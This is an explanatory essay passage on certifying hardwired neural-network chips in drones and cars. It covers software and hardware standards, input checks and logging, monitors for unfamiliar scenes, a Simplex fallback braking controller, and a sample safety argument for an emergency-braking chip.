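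Most small drones don't have to meet DO-178C or DO-254. In the EU, a drone under 25 kilograms generally needs no individual approval if it flies low, within the pilot's sight and away from crowds. For riskier flights, the operator has to assess the danger and show how to control it. A small company could therefore fly a hardwired network on a drone long before an airliner could use one.

### Are built-in weights software or hardware?

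Whether fixed weights count as hardware or software can depend on how the designer stores them. In *HaShiFlex*, each weight is built from wires and adders, which most engineers would call hardware. In a compute-in-ROM chip, the same weight would be a value in read-only memory. Engineers normally treat a program in read-only memory as software even if nobody can change it, so they could treat the weights the same way. DO-254 leaves developers to classify such firmware as hardware or software. Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, which could include weights in read-only memory.

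Whether the network is classified as hardware or software matters less for safety than it seems, because neither classification requires evidence about the training data. Software standards require tests that exercise the code. The code for a neuron multiplies, adds and checks whether the sum is negative, so one test with a positive sum and one with a negative sum exercise every line. In a large network, a single picture usually does this because some neurons get positive sums and others negative ones, so a network that had learned nothing useful would pass just as easily.

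Hardware tests also can't show whether a network was trained on suitable data. They compare each circuit with its specification, which includes the trained weights. If the training pictures had too few cyclists, the chip can match its specification and still miss cyclists. To assess the data, developers have to use documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's guidance, which apply to trained models in both software and hardware.

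There is still a good argument that treating the network as hardware simplifies approval. If the network runs on a graphics processor, the carmaker has to show that the operating system, drivers and other programs can't delay or corrupt its calculation, and other companies may have written much of that code. A hardwired pipeline uses none of this software, so its timing is easier to prove. The approved weights also can't change later.

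One counterargument is that the hardest questions are about what the network learned, and they are the same whatever circuit runs it. One ACAS Xu network gave advice that disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate, and a perfect chip running that network would have given the same bad advice, though more predictably.

The reply is stronger for camera networks, where the doubt is mainly about learned behaviour. For a small control network with a few measured inputs, simpler execution could remove a larger share of the work. A well-designed chip with loadable weights can offer some of that benefit too.

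As aircraft makers moved more functions from software into custom chips, those functions could fall outside the software standard, until DO-254 brought them under a comparable process. An authority is unlikely to exempt a trained network from scrutiny just because it is built into hardware.

### Input checks, logs, self-tests and version records

Removing the software stack also removes the code that checked the camera, kept records and tested the hardware. A small separate processor could do these jobs, but its software would need approval. Fixed circuits can do some of these jobs instead.

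A simple circuit can check the network's input for missing, repeated or damaged pictures if the camera numbers each picture and adds a checksum. At 30 pictures a second, a timer can raise an alarm if none arrives for 40 milliseconds. The circuit can also compare successive pictures. Sensor noise makes real pictures differ slightly even when the car is parked, so two identical ones suggest that the camera has frozen. Dirt that hides part of the view is harder to detect and may require a separate small neural network.

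Logging takes much more memory. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the recorder in an automated car helps investigators find out whether the person or the system was driving and whether the system followed its fallback procedure. A May 2026 change to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, sets the recording period for images at seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Because a crash can happen at any time, the recorder always has to hold the last seven seconds, or 210 pictures at 30 a second. Even at the 224 by 224 pixels that *HaShiFlex* uses, these would take up 32 megabytes without compression, so they belong in a separate memory chip.

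Fixed weights make these records easier to use. Investigators can run the recorded pictures through another chip made from the same masks and compare the outputs with the log. If the outputs differ, the original chip probably had a fault, and if they match, the error probably came from the network itself. The test works only if the recorder keeps the exact pixels the network received and the contents of any adapters.

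The chip can test itself without software by using the stored test pictures. ISO 26262 requires the system to detect a dangerous fault and react before it can cause harm. A test after every ten pictures may be too slow for emergency braking, so the chip could also run each camera picture twice, as described earlier.

The version record can be a number that the chip sends on request. The designer should set this number with the same masks as the weights, so that a chip with new weights can't carry an old number. Adapters and other rewritable parts need their own version numbers and checksums. When a workshop replaces the chip, it also has to update the car's records, even though no software has changed.

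### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A network gives an answer even for a scene unlike anything in its training data, and it may appear very confident. Networks usually turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. For two categories, the result depends only on the difference between the scores:

share of the first category = e^(first score − second score) ÷ (e^(first score − second score) + 1)

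The network might give an ordinary street a score of 2 for "clear road" and 0 for "obstacle", which converts to 88% for a clear road. It might give a trailer lying on its side, which it was not trained on, scores of 5 and 1. These convert to 98%, so the output would appear more certain of a clear road for the trailer than for the ordinary street.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) tested a better monitor in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They divided the network's scores by a large number before applying softmax. They also changed each picture slightly to raise the network's confidence, which rises more for familiar pictures. In one test, a network trained on small photographs in ten categories had to reject pictures of other things. When the monitors were set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, plain softmax wrongly accepted 34.7% of the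 unfamiliar ones and the new method wrongly accepted 4.3%.

A monitor that rejects 5% of familiar pictures would raise far too many false alarms in a car. At 30 pictures a second, it would raise three every two seconds. Requiring three rejections in a row before an alarm would cut this to about 14 an hour if the errors were independent. But successive pictures look much alike, so the real number would probably be higher.

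The method would also be difficult to use on a hardwired chip, because finding the right change to the picture requires calculating backwards through the network, and a chip built only for inference has no circuits for this. Dividing the scores is easy if the chip outputs the scores and not just the winning category.

A monitor can also work separately from the main network. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error serves as a warning. They tested it in a driving simulator with conditions missing from the driving network's training data, such as rain, fog and snow. The monitor predicted 77% of the driving failures up to six seconds in advance.

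Both experiments ran networks as software, on small photographs or simulated roads, so they don't show how well a monitor would work with a hardwired chip in traffic. An autoencoder would not need access to the chip's fixed layers. Engineers could keep its weights rewritable and retrain it when cities introduce new kinds of barrier, but the system would then again need update code and a memory to protect.

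A monitor that needs less computation could compare the 1,280 features that *HaShiFlex* calculates before its last layer with their averages over the training pictures, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. This takes about 1,280 subtractions and multiplications for each average, compared with 300 million multiply-accumulates for the network itself. The designer has to connect the monitor to these features before manufacture.

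*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a second chip on the one that runs the network. This guard chip would monitor the network chip's inputs, outputs, temperature and activity, and backup models could take over if it detected a problem. A carmaker could combine a hardwired network with an updatable guard. The guard would have to check the network's answers, because the power readings looked normal in the proton-beam test that produced 39 wrong "bird" answers.

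No monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes will catch every mistake. A network can miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street in good light, and the monitor will raise no alarm because the scene is familiar.

### A simple controller that takes over

Detecting a problem is useful only if the vehicle can respond safely. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture for this. A complex controller, here the neural network, normally steers the vehicle, and a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly is available to stop or land it. A switch transfers control to the simple controller while there is still enough time and space to prevent an accident.

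Take a car that moves at 15 metres a second. The simple controller needs 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 7.5 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 15 × 0.2 + 225 ÷ 15 = 3 + 15 = 18 metres

If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks. The switch therefore has to act when an obstacle in the car's path is 19.5 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors. Until then, the network can plan any path. The proof concerns only the formula, the brakes and the distance sensor, so it doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's weights.

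On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, which increases the switching distance to about 33 metres. If engineers use this figure for all conditions, the switch will often interrupt the network on dry roads, but if they use the dry figure, it will act too late in the rain. A road sensor would help, but engineers would then have to cover it in the safety argument too.

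The distance must come from a source other than the network, such as radar or lidar. Otherwise, a pedestrian the network fails to detect will also be missing from the switch's data. The Delft racing drone could have the same problem, because a corrupted position estimate would affect both the network and a conventional fallback controller.

American F-16 fighters have used a similar arrangement since 2014. A system takes control from the pilot and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. The system doesn't intervene until almost the last moment, because pilots would switch it off if it interrupted normal flying. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft including drones, describes how to use this approach with functions that are too complex to verify in full.

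A fallback also has to leave the vehicle in a safe state. A car can stop safely in a car park, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that under the new UN rules, a car must bring itself into a "mitigated risk condition" if its user does not respond to a request to take over. Hovering is not always safe for a drone either. In the cardboard tunnel, the Crazyflie stopped in front of the obstacle, then drifted into it.

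### A safety argument for an emergency-braking chip

Suppose a supplier wants approval for a hardwired camera chip that detects pedestrians in towns and requests emergency braking at 20 to 60 kilometres an hour. The driver remains responsible for the car. In Europe, UN Regulation 152 covers this kind of braking, and the rules for automated driving don't apply. The brakes act only if radar confirms an object ahead, and the carmaker can switch the function off with a setting in rewritable memory.

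The chip can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking without reason. Missing a pedestrian leaves the driver no worse off than without the system, unless the driver has come to rely on it, but needless braking creates a new danger. The supplier has to argue that both errors are rare enough.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects pedestrians reliably in the stated conditions (**weakest step**) | Recorded drives that played no part in training | Customers may meet situations that the recordings lack |
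| The chip computes exactly the tested network | Bit-for-bit comparison with the model and a check of the layout | The checking tools could contain errors |
| Every answer arrives in time | Timing analysis of the fixed pipeline | The camera connection could cause delays |
| Chip faults rarely cause harm | Two runs per picture, test pictures and a failure-rate calculation | The test pictures could miss a permanent defect |
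| Bad inputs and unfamiliar scenes rarely cause false braking | Input checks, a scene monitor and confirmation by radar | Camera and radar could both mistake a harmless object for a danger |
| The carmaker can limit the harm from an error it discovers later | Logs and the off switch | Drivers lose the protection while the function is off |

Hardwiring strengthens the claims about computation and timing, but not the claim about detecting pedestrians. If the network detects all of 3,000 pedestrians in independent tests, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. This holds only if customers encounter the same mix of pedestrians as in the tests. Even then, if one in 10,000 is a wheelchair user crossing a dark road in the rain, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains no such case, so a network that misses all of them could still pass.

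The supplier could gather more evidence by first running the same weights on a loadable-weight chip in customers' cars, without letting it brake. If 10,000 cars each drive 40 kilometres a day, they cover 3 million kilometres in about a week. If the chip makes no false braking requests over that distance, the supplier can conclude with 95% confidence that such requests occur less than once per million kilometres. The test should also cover other seasons and cities, since a week of driving in June provides no evidence about how the chip performs in snow.

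Missed pedestrians are harder to count in this trial, because the car has no record of a person its network failed to detect. The supplier could search for moments when the driver braked hard or the radar detected something the network missed, but some misses would produce neither sign.

If a hardwired network turns out to miss something after it is sold, the supplier can't retrain it. An approver should therefore ask for more evidence about the network's learned behaviour than for a network with loadable weights, even if the supplier needs to provide less evidence about how the chip runs it.
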